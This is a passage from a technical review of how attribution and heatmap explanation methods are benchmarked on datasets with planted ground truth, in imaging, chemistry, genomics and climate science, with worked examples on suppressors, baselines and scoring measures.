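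Each problem comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. The second is smoothed noise, which varies gradually, so a pixel just outside a shape has nearly the same background value as one just inside, and the network can use the outside pixel to remove noise from the inside one. The third is a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. This makes 12 datasets of 40,000 images each.

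Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a CNN on each problem. The linear classifier did no better than guessing on the three nonlinear problems, so the table omits its results for those problems. For the other combinations of model and problem, they adjusted the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%.

| Problem | Network | White noise | Smoothed noise | Photographs |
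|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear classifier | 89.7% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Linear | Fully connected | 87.9% | 100.0% | 86.2% |
| Linear | CNN | 90.1% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Multiplicative | Fully connected | 85.8% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| Multiplicative | CNN | 100.0% | 98.5% | 91.3% |
| Moving shapes | Fully connected | 88.9% | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Moving shapes | CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| XOR | Fully connected | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
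| XOR | CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers ran 16 explanation methods on correctly classified images and compared them with four heatmaps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of two edge detectors (Sobel and Laplace filters). Two of their measures were the share of a heatmap's total score that falls on the tetrominoes and the earth mover's distance, which reflects how far the scores would have to move to cover the shapes evenly. Both penalise scores outside the shapes more than missed pixels inside them, since a network may need only part of a shape. Both also use absolute values, so they don't penalise methods for losing signs, as the α1β0 rule does.

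Two 256-pixel tetrominoes together cover 12.5% of the image, and the smaller moving one covers 1.6%. Random scores, a useful baseline, would put about those shares of the total score on the shapes, or slightly more because blurring enlarges them.

No method was best in every setting, and many often failed to do significantly better than random or edge-detection heatmaps. The Laplace filter beat nearly all the explanation methods on the moving-shapes and XOR problems with smoothed backgrounds. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and on XOR with white noise, but worse when the shapes moved. Explanations were better for the CNN when the shapes moved, and relatively better for the fully connected network on the multiplicative and XOR problems.

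The Laplace filter scores well because it compares each pixel with its neighbours, which cancels a smooth background and leaves the edges of the shape. This is the image version of $x_1 - x_2$. But the filter would produce the same heatmap for an untrained network, so its high score is not evidence of faithfulness. The test measures how well a heatmap locates the signal in the image, which can often be done without the network.

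### Are suppressors to blame for the lower scores?

Most explanation methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on white noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. The networks' accuracies fit this account. On the linear problem, the shapes had a lower weight in the mixture with smoothed noise (0.02) than with white noise (0.03), yet accuracy rose from about 90% to 100%, probably because the networks had learned to subtract the background.

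However, the fainter shapes could also have lowered the explanation scores. The drop was clearest for the moving shapes, whose weight fell from 0.575 to 0.375. In the multiplicative problem, the weight fell from 0.64 to 0.04. XOR is the fairest comparison because it alone used the same weight, 0.1, for both kinds of noise. Clark and colleagues suggest fixing the strength of the shapes instead, though their concern is that the moving shapes stood out too much.

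The definition also has a gap when applied to XOR. Every tetromino pixel is brighter than the background in half the images of each class and darker in the other half. No single pixel is therefore associated with the class, so none may count as important under Wilming and colleagues' requirement. Clark and colleagues still describe their XOR reference, which contains all the tetromino pixels, as equivalent to that definition. They can justify the reference by their broader wording, which also includes pixels associated with the class "by construction".

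Counting joint associations would make the tetromino pixels important, but it would also make suppressors important again, since $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine $y$. The two cases differ in how the researchers made the data. The class determines how the two tetrominoes are combined but does not affect the background. So for interactions, the reference depends on causal knowledge, as Martin and Haufe's argument would suggest.

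### Newer methods and a watermark test

Gjølbye and colleagues adapted Pattern to nonlinear networks. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a local linear model such as LIME's and replaces its weights with covariances calculated from training examples near the input being explained. They illustrate it with a version of XOR,

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d,$$

in which the class is the sign of $s_1s_2$. A network can recover this product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. With $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 4$, the slopes of the product are 2, 1 and −1, so Gradient gives the suppressor $x_3$ a score. In this example PatternLocal keeps the ratio of the first two scores and sets the third to zero.

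Gjølbye and colleagues calculate the covariances with the local model's output instead of the true class, because using the class would "explain the task, not the model". This ties the explanation more closely to the network, but the explanation still assigns zero to $x_3$, an input that the network needs.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods on XOR and moving shapes, though the edge detectors matched or beat it on moving shapes with smoothed noise. The researchers tuned the settings of PatternLocal and several competitors by comparing heatmaps with the known answer on validation images. Scientists can't do this with real data, so they may get worse results.

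In the second test, a CNN had to tell compact artificial lesions from irregular ones in brain scans. Only 3% of PatternLocal's total score fell on the lesions, compared with 11% for Integrated Gradients and 4% for the Laplace filter. Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that many small scores across the image inflated the error, and they think it is more realistic to assess only the most important regions. But the full-map scores don't fit their conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperformed existing methods on both benchmarks.

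*Feature salience* (2026) questions whether heatmaps mainly reflect either kind of importance. The study trained image classifiers on pictures with no watermark, with watermarks that depended on the class, or with watermarks unrelated to it. The explanation methods behaved much like edge detectors and gave watermarks substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels. The study concludes that heatmaps depend more on visual prominence than on what the network learned. Similarly, in the earlier shift experiment, changing how pixels were coded moved the scores of Input×Gradient away from the shapes.

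A high score for a watermark is also hard to interpret. If the watermark is related to the class, the network may be using it as a shortcut. If it isn't, the network may be using parts of the watermark to cancel out the rest. This is called suppression, and it is harmless as long as watermarks stay the same.

### What a dataset should declare

In the first example, two heatmaps for the input $(5, 4)$ get opposite results under the two definitions.

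| Heatmap | Mean squared error against the network's attribution | Share of absolute score on the informative input |
|---|---|---|
| $(5, -4)$ | 0 | 56% |
| $(1, 0)$ | 16 | 100% |

An explanation method can do better on the second measure when the network is worse. If $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, the best prediction a network can make without using $x_2$ is $0.5x_1$, which explains half the variance in $y$. Input×Gradient gives this network scores of 2.5 and 0, which are correct under both definitions. Once the network learns to use $x_2$, it predicts $y$ perfectly, but the same method fails the association test.

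A dataset's documentation should therefore state whether its reference describes the known rule, the trained network or associations in the data. These differ even without suppressors. In the additive temperature dataset, a grid point whose contribution was always zero could still be associated with the output through its neighbours. The documentation should also state whether the inputs produce the outcome, as in the reservoir, or the outcome shows up in the inputs, as in the tetromino images. If there are suppressors, it should report how much they improve predictions.

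*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform that does some of this. Researchers upload the code for an explanation method, which the platform runs on hidden test images and ranks on a leaderboard. The planned datasets include the tetrominoes, the artificial lesions and the linear images. According to the platform, its references come from the process that generated the data. It also supplies trained networks, so everyone tests their methods on the same ones.

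Clark and colleagues say that for the comparison to be fair, the networks should ideally learn only the planted patterns. They infer from the explanations that in practice the networks also use suppressors, which is circular because the platform counts the same scores as errors. A direct check would be to change only the background beside a tetromino and see whether the network's output changes. If it does, a score there may accurately reflect what the network uses, and the leaderboard should not count it as a failure of faithfulness.

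## What have such tests shown in genomics, chemistry and other sciences?

Researchers in other fields have planted known answers in molecules, DNA sequences, rendered scenes and brain scans. Most of them know only which atoms, DNA letters or pixels should matter, whereas Mamalakis and colleagues knew the exact contribution of every grid point in their temperature maps. Knowing which inputs should matter is enough to expose some serious errors, but not to check whether a method gets the size or direction of an effect right.

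### Planted rules for drug binding

Drug developers train networks to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, and they want to know which part of the molecule is responsible. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) replaced real binding measurements with labels from 16 rules they made up. Under one rule, a molecule counts as binding if it contains a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, which are three common groups of atoms. For each rule, they selected real molecules from a public database, with equal numbers containing each combination of the rule's groups, so that the presence of one group did not predict the presence of another.

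The researchers trained two kinds of graph neural network, which treat a molecule as atoms and the connections between them, and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients. They evaluated the explanations by attribution AUC, the probability that a random atom from a required group gets a higher attribution than a random atom from the rest of the molecule. Guessing gives 0.5. For forbidden groups, they first reversed the signs of the attributions, because those atoms should lower the prediction. The model AUC in the table is the probability that the network ranks a random binding molecule above a random non-binding one.

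| Rule | Model AUC, two networks | Attribution AUC, two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 and 1.0 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 and 1.0 | 0.89 and 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.77 and 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 and 0.99 | 0.70 and 0.60 |

The low scores could come from the networks or from Integrated Gradients. To find out, McCloskey and colleagues looked for atoms that scored high but weren't part of the rule, and made small changes there. The network gave one molecule that satisfied the rule in the last row a binding probability of 0.97. They altered some ring atoms with misplaced scores and inserted a carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.20. The heatmap had correctly marked atoms the network relied on, but the network had learned the wrong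 rule.

They found at least one such change for every rule without a high attribution AUC. This is good evidence, but they chose the changes by hand. They also didn't compare these changes with random ones of the same size, or with changes to molecules whose heatmaps looked right, so some of the networks may simply have been fragile.

The same procedure can check a real dataset. For molecules tested against the protein ADRB2, the researchers wrote down one hypothesis about what causes binding, relabelled the molecules to match it and trained a new network. The network's model AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11, meaning that the attributions mostly ranked the atoms in the rule below the others. Only one part of the rule, a charged nitrogen group, stood out consistently. A small change that made a molecule break the rule lowered the prediction only from 0.999 to 0.995. The molecules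 evidently didn't vary enough for a network to learn the full rule, and a network trained on the real measurements could have the same problem.

Simpler models can fail in the same way. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) reports very high AUCs but poor attribution scores for models including logistic regression and random forests. It also confirms, using hand-altered molecules, that the models had weaknesses where the attributions were wrong.

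### Molecules in which no atom stands out

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, labelled 50,000 real molecules for seven tasks. The easiest are detecting boron, phosphorus or any halogen. Others involve larger structures, such as indole (two fused rings), more than four rings, or any of a list of patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. They separately test cases such as a network deciding that a molecule contains no boron, where no particular atom is the reason for the decision.

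When the structure is present, they measure how well the heatmap ranks its atoms above the rest, where guessing would score 0.5. When it is absent, the heatmap passes if it contains no outliers, defined as scores more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile or below the lower one. The table gives averages across the tasks for their most accurate type of network. SubgraphX searches for influential groups of atoms, and PGMExplainer models how the prediction depends on the inputs.

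| Method | Ranking when the structure is present | Share without outliers when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The methods that were best at locating a structure in molecules often highlighted something even in molecules without it. A chemist who looked only at molecules with the structure would miss this weakness.

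However, even random scores would almost always pass the outlier test. If a method assigned each atom a random number between 0 and 1, the quartiles would be near 0.25 and 0.75, and an outlier would have to lie below −0.5 or above 1.5. The same scores would get only 0.5 for ranking. Proszewska and colleagues report the two results separately, partly because a method can have a good average and still fail one of the tests.

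An explanation method can also fail the test without being wrong. The researchers point out that the network's output can be more sensitive to some atoms than to others even when none of them is relevant. Gradient measures this sensitivity, so an uneven heatmap may be correct, but it would be a mistake to read it as a map of structures the network had found.

Unlike McCloskey's group, Proszewska and colleagues have good evidence that their networks learned most of the rules. When they replaced the important atoms with carbon, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole. This shows that the networks needed those atoms, but they could have relied on other atoms too. A second test suggests they did not, because the networks still recognised boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole at least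 98% of the time in artificial molecules made of random combinations of atoms. The networks are therefore unlikely to be the cause of the poor explanations on these four tasks. The evidence is weaker for the drug-screening patterns, where F1 fell only from 94% to 40% and there was no test on random molecules.

### Motifs in DNA

A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help control genes by binding to short patterns in the sequence, known as motifs. In the simplest test, researchers insert a motif into a random string of these letters and train a network to detect it. In real DNA, motifs tend to occur at certain positions and often work together, and the same motif can occur where it has no effect.

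Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, kept this complexity. They started with real 400-letter stretches of DNA that are accessible to proteins in one type of human cell, and compared them with stretches accessible only in other types. They used software to find the motifs in both groups, then shuffled the rest of each sequence and put the motifs back in their original places. They built both groups' backgrounds from the same sequences, so a network couldn't tell the groups apart by their overall share of G and C.

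This made the data more realistic, but because the labels come from real cells, no known rule connects them to the motifs. The researchers still know where the motifs are. The two CNNs they trained also learned the task only moderately well, with AUCs between 0.77 and 0.85. To score a heatmap, they ranked the letters by absolute score and measured how well this ranking separated motif letters from the background.

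DeepLIFT tended to do best. In-silico mutagenesis, which is similar to occlusion but replaces each letter with the other three in turn, usually came second. Prakash and colleagues suggest that changing one letter may not be enough to disable a motif, and that some marked motifs may have no effect because they lack the right surroundings. In the second case, mutagenesis lost points for correctly giving those motifs low scores.

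A method based on Grad-CAM had done well on an earlier, simpler test with a single motif, but did poorly here. The reason is in how Grad-CAM weights each filter. If $A_i^k$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $i$, and $y$ is the output, the weight is the average slope over all $L$ positions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_i^k}.$$

Suppose a filter has four positions, two of which contain a copy of a motif and have an activation of 1. The slope is 2 at the centre copy and 0 at the edge copy and the two empty positions. The average slope is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both copies a score of 0.5. Multiplying each activation by its own slope gives the correct scores of 2 for the centre copy and 0 for the edge copy. In the simpler test, the motif counted wherever it was, so the averaging did little harm.

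Integrated Gradients sometimes scored worse than Input×Gradient, the method it was designed to improve on. The networks take each DNA letter as four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. Integrated Gradients evaluates the network along a path between two inputs, and the path from A to C passes through (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which isn't a letter and never occurs in training. Prakash and colleagues found that the output could move away from its final value along this path. Temperature anomalies have less of this problem because half of an anomaly is still a possible temperature.

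Newer datasets plant interactions more directly. In *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, positive sequences contain pairs of motifs 8 to 15 letters apart, while negative sequences contain motifs from the same pool at least 40 letters apart. A heatmap that highlights two motifs can't show that they matter only as a pair. *BaGGLS* (2025) therefore adds a statistical model that searches the Integrated Gradients scores for pairs of motifs that act together. Its test data contain a two-part motif with a fixed order and spacing, and *BaGGLS* measures how often the correct pair is among the 20 strongest effects.

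### Planted variants in human genomes

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, worked with whole genomes. They trained fully connected networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 people, and added 400 artificial variants to the data. For each one they calculated

$$z = \rho y + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\, e,$$

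where $y$ is a person's standardised height and $e$ is random noise, and then converted $z$ into a genotype. The result has a chosen strength of association with height. Reynolds and Pan call these variants causal, but height determines them and not the other way round, as with the tetromino images, where the class determined the shapes. The test shows whether a method finds informative inputs.

They measured the share of planted variants that ranked in the top 1% of all variants, which would be 1% by chance. Adding Smooth Gradient's noise averaging raised this share by about 0.16 on average. But the top 1% has more than 5,000 places, so a method could find all 400 planted variants and still rank thousands of others above them. The planted variants were also probably easier to find than real ones. Real variants often have correlated neighbours, and a method can spread importance across them,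 while the planted variants are related to other variants only through height.

### Does the network need the motif?

Some tests use real binding sites instead of planted ones. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three large DNA models to predict where five transcription factors bind, and compared heatmaps from five methods with a database of known sites. In each sequence, they found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much it overlapped the known site. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. For SP1 and TBP, nearly all overlaps were close to zero.

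Zhou and colleagues chose SP1 and TBP because SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. They interpret the low overlaps as a failure of the explanations. But they matched the negative sequences by chromosome and length, and don't mention matching them by letter frequencies. A network could therefore predict SP1 binding from the share of G and C in the whole sequence, and a faithful heatmap would then be spread over all of it. This would be consistent with their deletion test, in which masking the highest-scoring letters hardly lowered the prediction for either factor. Prakash and colleagues prevent this particular shortcut by using matched backgrounds.

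Overlap scores also need a chance level. If a motif of length $m$ lies well inside a sequence of length $W$, a randomly placed stretch of the same length overlaps it on average by a fraction

$$\frac{m}{W - m + 1}.$$

In a 400-letter sequence, the chance level is about 0.05 for a 20-letter motif and 0.015 for a 6-letter one. An overlap of 0.05 would be no better than guessing for the long motif, but more than three times the chance level for the short one. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) found that the chance level varied 3.6-fold across 268 factors, and that correcting for it changed which published results counted as successes. The correction can't explain the contrast between CTCF and SP1, because an overlap of 0.5 is far above chance for either motif. It matters when scores are close to zero.

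### Questions about rendered objects

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects on a grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the correct heatmap should highlight that sphere. The correct region changes with the question, even for the same picture, so a method can't do well by highlighting every object.

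Their main score, mass accuracy, is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the right object, much like the share on the tetrominoes in XAI-TRIS. They made all the heatmap's values positive before calculating it. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. On those questions, LRP averaged 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, Gradient 0.49 and Input×Gradient 0.43. The researchers chose the best settings for each method by checking them against the known answer, as Gjølbye and colleagues did for PatternLocal. With the settings its inventors recommend, Smooth Gradient would have scored at least 0.10 lower.

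The reference masks are less certain for complex questions. To count the objects of the same size as a brown sphere, a network has to use information about the sphere, the objects it counts, and perhaps the ones it rules out. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant objects can be chosen in more than one way, and they provide several masks for each complex question.

Object size also matters. Gradient's average rose from 0.49 to 0.82 when the researchers used only questions about objects that covered many pixels. They attribute such increases to easier questions, but a larger object also contains more of a blurry heatmap.

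### Artificial lesions in brain scans

In *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) added three to five artificial lesions to each of thousands of real brain images. All the lesions in an image were either compact or irregular, and a CNN had to tell which. To score a heatmap for an image with $n$ lesion pixels, they took the $n$ pixels with the highest absolute scores and calculated the share that lay inside lesions.

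Most of the networks were more than 90% accurate. But even on 2,371 images that every network classified correctly, individual explanations ranged from very good to very poor, and a doctor who sees a single heatmap can't tell how good it is.

Some of the low scores may not reflect errors by the explanation methods. Since all the lesions in an image are of the same type, a network can classify the image from just one of them. Suppose an image has four lesions of 50 pixels each and the network relies on one. A faithful heatmap gives its 50 highest values to that lesion's pixels, but the researchers count the top 200 pixels. The other 150 could fall almost anywhere, so the heatmap could score as low as 25%. The same heatmap could score close to 100% on mass accuracy. Oliveira and colleagues observed that explanations generally missed some of the lesions, which could be a fault of the methods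 or could mean that the networks didn't use those lesions.

Networks that had first trained on everyday photographs classified lesions more accurately than networks that had first learned to tell men's brain scans from women's. But among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans had better explanations, so choosing the network with the best predictions may not give the best heatmaps.

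The task is artificial, because doctors don't normally need to separate round lesions from irregular ones. The researchers avoided the more natural task of telling healthy brains from diseased ones because they couldn't define a correct explanation for "healthy". B-XAIC's outlier test is one attempt to address that problem.

### Exact contributions and region masks

A region mask marks the inputs that ought to matter but doesn't give their contributions. The tests therefore differ in what they can detect.

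| Test | Known in advance |
|---|---|
| Mamalakis and colleagues, temperature maps | Size and sign of every grid point's contribution |
| McCloskey and colleagues | Atoms in each group, and whether the group is required or forbidden |
| Proszewska and colleagues | Atoms and bonds in the structure, or that it is absent |
| Prakash and colleagues | Positions of motifs, but not which ones affect the label |
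| Arras and colleagues | Pixels of the relevant object or objects |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Pixels of all the lesions |

Suppose four inputs contribute 3, −2, 0 and 0, and the mask contains the first two. The heatmaps $(3, -2, 0, 0)$, $(-3, 2, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 4, 0, 0)$ all have a mass accuracy of 1 in absolute values, because they assign nothing outside the mask. Their pattern correlations with the true contributions are 1, −1 and −0.53. Mass accuracy doesn't show that the second heatmap reverses every sign, or that the third gives most of the credit to an input that lowered the output. McCloskey and colleagues can detect some sign errors because they know which groups prevent binding, but they don't know how much each atom in a group should count.

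Scoring against masks also penalises networks that make good use of context. Oliveira and colleagues multiply each lesion by the brain image behind it, so nearby tissue can act as a suppressor variable. When it does, a faithful attribution will include pixels outside the mask. The score can't distinguish this from reliance on a shortcut such as a watermark.

Researchers can reduce this problem by making the context uninformative, as Arras and colleagues tried to do with a plain grey background. When researchers choose the rule themselves, they can also create a reference that is more detailed than a mask. Proszewska and colleagues calculate an exact reference from the rule, without a trained network. For example, if a structure counts only when all six of its atoms are present, Shapley values give each atom one sixth of the credit. This reference still depends on a convention for dividing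 credit, and the credit may be divided differently in a trained network.

### Do the same methods win everywhere?

Methods rank differently from field to field, partly because the scores measure different things. On the circles and squares, the α1β0 rule of LRP was the worst method because it lost the signs. In the rendered scenes, the best version of LRP used α1β0 in every layer except the first, where it used a special rule for pixels. Arras and colleagues had made every heatmap positive, so losing the signs didn't lower the rule's score, and its smooth heatmaps were an advantage.

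Gradient's results also depend on the measure. Its correlation with the true contributions on the temperature maps was near zero, but Reynolds and Pan found that it had the best combined score for recall, precision and stability. They averaged the absolute values of its scores over about 33,000 people, which gives a general measure of how strongly the network responds to each variant.

Results on the importance of the baseline are more consistent. In the rendered scenes, Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline and 0.27 with black. The average colour is close to the grey background, so the background gets little credit. With black, the whole background differs from the baseline, much as it did in the shift experiment. Prakash and colleagues found that DeepLIFT worked better with shuffled DNA sequences as baselines than with all zeros, and that using more shuffled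 sequences helped, up to about 20.

Grad-CAM did poorly on DNA and was among the worst methods on the rendered scenes. On the hand-built CNN, it highlighted copies of a pattern in positions that didn't matter. Grad-CAM averages over positions, which can explain all three results.

Networks that predicted more accurately often had better explanations, but this depended on the task. Across the networks in B-XAIC, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of atom scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for the four tasks involving larger structures, but from −0.13 to 0.20 for detecting single atoms. One likely reason is that nearly all the networks had mastered the single-atom tasks, so their accuracy differed very little.

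## Do results on synthetic data hold for real data?

Suppose Integrated Gradients has done well on the synthetic temperature maps, and a scientist uses it to explain a network that predicts real rainfall from real sea surface temperatures. The heatmap highlights the Indian Ocean. To conclude that the Indian Ocean affects the rainfall, the scientist must infer both that the method has explained this new network correctly and that the network relies on the Indian Ocean because of a real physical influence. Synthetic tests give some support for the first inference but almost none for the second, which depends on the data and the physical system.

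### What changes between the test and its use

An explanation method uses the same formula on real data, so errors caused by the formula carry over. The α1β0 rule of LRP lost the signs of the contributions on the temperature maps, the drawings and the ClimateNet weather maps. A good score on synthetic data carries over less reliably, because it also depended on the network and its training data.

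Noise is one of the largest differences. In the synthetic temperature dataset, a map determines its output exactly, whereas real rainfall also depends on weather that ocean temperatures can't predict. Suppose a linear rule has 458 independent inputs of variance 1, with slopes drawn at random with variance 1, and the noise has the same variance as the signal, 458. A scientist fits a linear regression to 1,800 maps, one for each month of a 150-year record. The error in each slope then has an average variance of

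$$\frac{458}{1800 - 458 - 1} \approx 0.34.$$

Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model, but its scores would have a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{1.34} = 0.86$ with the true contributions. If the grid points come in pairs with a correlation of 0.95, the error variance is ten times larger and the correlation between scores and true contributions falls to about 0.47. With 900,000 maps, that correlation would be above 0.99 in both cases. A method that makes no errors of its own can therefore perform very well in the test and still represent the real drivers poorly.

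Unmeasured inputs act like extra noise if they are unrelated to the measured ones. If they are related, the network uses the measured inputs as substitutes for the unmeasured ones, and more data won't correct this.

Other differences between synthetic tests and real applications make the explanation method's task harder. Deeper networks can have noisier gradients, and when inputs interact, sound methods can give different explanations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, citing Silva and Keller (2024), gives nonlinear interactions between coupled physical processes as one reason explanations are hard to interpret in Earth science.

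The data may also change after training. *Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) warns that a network can use correlations created by a confounder, a factor that influences both the inputs and the outcome, and then do badly on data without those correlations. A heatmap can be faithful to the network on both kinds of data, so a faithful heatmap doesn't show whether the network will still work when the data changes.

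The most relevant synthetic test would copy the application as closely as possible. A scientist could keep the real input maps, sample size and architecture, replace the real output with one computed from a known rule, and add enough noise to make the new output as hard to predict as the real one.

### Scores that don't need a known answer

Researchers can also evaluate explanation methods directly on the network they want to explain. Bommer and colleagues did this with 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 from the climate model CESM1. Their networks had to identify the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures. A fully connected network was right for 67% of the test maps, and a CNN with a single convolutional layer was right for 71%.

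They scored nine explanation methods on the first network and ten on the second, and compared each with a heatmap of random numbers. If $q$ is a method's result on some measure and $q_r$ is the random heatmap's result, the skill score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{q}{q_r} \quad \text{if 0 is the best result}, \qquad S = \frac{q - q_r}{1 - q_r} \quad \text{if 1 is the best result}.$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than random. The table gives the main results for the fully connected network.

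| Property | What the score rewards | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The heatmap changes little when small noise is added to the input | 0.85 to 0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Masking high-scoring grid points changes the prediction | Up to 0.6 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule; up to 0.42 for α1β0; lower for Gradient and its variants |
| Randomisation | The heatmap changes when the network's weights are disturbed | 0.58 to 0.99, with Gradient and its variants ahead |
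| Complexity | A few grid points have most of the total score | At most 0.47, slightly better for attribution methods |
| Localisation | The highest scores fall in the North Atlantic | Low for every method, highest for α1β0 |

Some of these scores are easier to get than others. Bommer and colleagues measured robustness against a random heatmap that they redrew every time they disturbed the input, so the baseline changed completely. A fixed drawing of the continents would get a perfect robustness score but zero for randomisation. The complexity and localisation scores favour concentrated heatmaps, but if a network recognises the decade from warming across the whole globe, its correct heatmap is spread out. The researchers acknowledge that the low localisation scores may mean they chose an unsuitable region.

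For the fully connected network, the faithfulness ranking agrees with the known answers from the temperature maps. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule did best in both tests, α1β0 did worse, and Gradient did badly because it measures sensitivity. This agreement is useful evidence for the first inference because the data, task and scoring method all differed. However, the results for the three best methods are less independent than they look, because the z rule and Input×Gradient are the same method in a ReLU network.

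For CNNs, the methods rank differently on the synthetic images and the climate data. Composite LRP was the best method on the circles and squares, but on the climate CNN it was less faithful than most other attribution methods, although it was the most robust. Deep SHAP matched Integrated Gradients on the circles and squares but also fell behind on the climate CNN. Bommer and colleagues attribute composite LRP's result to it giving up faithfulness for a simpler heatmap, and Deep SHAP's partly to correlated inputs.

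The two rankings may also differ for other reasons. The reference for the drawings gave every pixel of a frame a score of the same magnitude, which favoured smooth heatmaps. The faithfulness score for the climate CNN came from a deletion test, and such tests usually give the network unnatural inputs. The two groups also use the name "composite LRP" for different mixtures of rules. A scientist choosing a method for a CNN therefore can't rely on either ranking alone.

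The choice of explanation method can change what a scientist concludes. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the z rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, a region that earlier work had found important for this task. Bommer and colleagues chose the z rule for the fully connected network because of its scores, and suggested adding a sensitivity method to show other aspects of the decision.

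### Thresholds and impossible maps

It is reasonable to expect an explanation to be robust where a small change in the input barely changes the outcome, but near a tipping point a correct explanation has to change quickly. Suppose a network with one input has an output that stays at 0 up to $x = 1$ and then rises steeply to 10 at $x = 1.1$. With a baseline of zero, completeness requires the input's score to be 0 at $x = 1$ and 10 at $x = 1.1$. A method that gave nearly the same score at both points would be wrong at one or both.

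Higgs and colleagues show that in the corridor between the Lorenz system's wings, small changes in $x$ or $y$ can send the system along a very different path. If the equations are known, one can check whether the heatmap changes as much as the reference does, rather than requiring it to stay the same. Otherwise, it would at least help to report how much the network's output changed.

The results also depend on how researchers disturb the input. If temperatures at two neighbouring grid points each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference between them has variance $2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$, or a standard deviation of 0.14. Warming one point by 1 and leaving the other at its average creates a difference about seven times that standard deviation. If temperatures are normally distributed, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred billion maps. The network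 has never been trained to handle such a map, so its response is weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

Even faint noise can do this. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 1% to each point's variance, but it doubles the variance of the difference from 0.02 to 0.04.

Hui and colleagues object to independent noise for this reason. They instead compare an input's explanation with the explanations of the closest 1% of states in the training data, all of which the simulator produced. For one-month forecasts with a CNN, all four methods they tested scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on this measure. For twelve-month forecasts, the three existing methods scored between 0.38 and 0.55, while their own method scored 0.80.

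Their method has a built-in advantage here because it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix, calculated from slopes over the whole training set, and rescales the result. Similar inputs therefore tend to get similar explanations, even if the network responds to them very differently. Comparing real states avoids impossible maps but still penalises a heatmap for changing when it should.

### A faithful heatmap can highlight something that isn't a cause

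Even if the heatmap shows exactly what the network relies on, the network may be relying on a consequence of the cause rather than on the cause. Training favors whatever predicts best, and a consequence may predict better than a poor measurement of the cause.

As a simplified example, let the strength of an El Niño equal $h$, the heat stored below the surface some months earlier, with variance 1. A few buoys measure this heat with an error of variance 1. Warm water also expands and raises the sea level, which satellites measure well. Let the sea level equal $h$ plus other influences of variance 0.25. The best linear prediction is

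$$\frac{1}{6}\,(\text{buoy reading}) + \frac{4}{6}\,(\text{sea level}).$$

A faithful explanation gives the sea level four times as much weight as the heat measurement. But in this example, raising the sea level without adding heat would not affect El Niño. A scientist who read the heatmap as a list of causes would choose the wrong variable, even though both the network and the method worked correctly.

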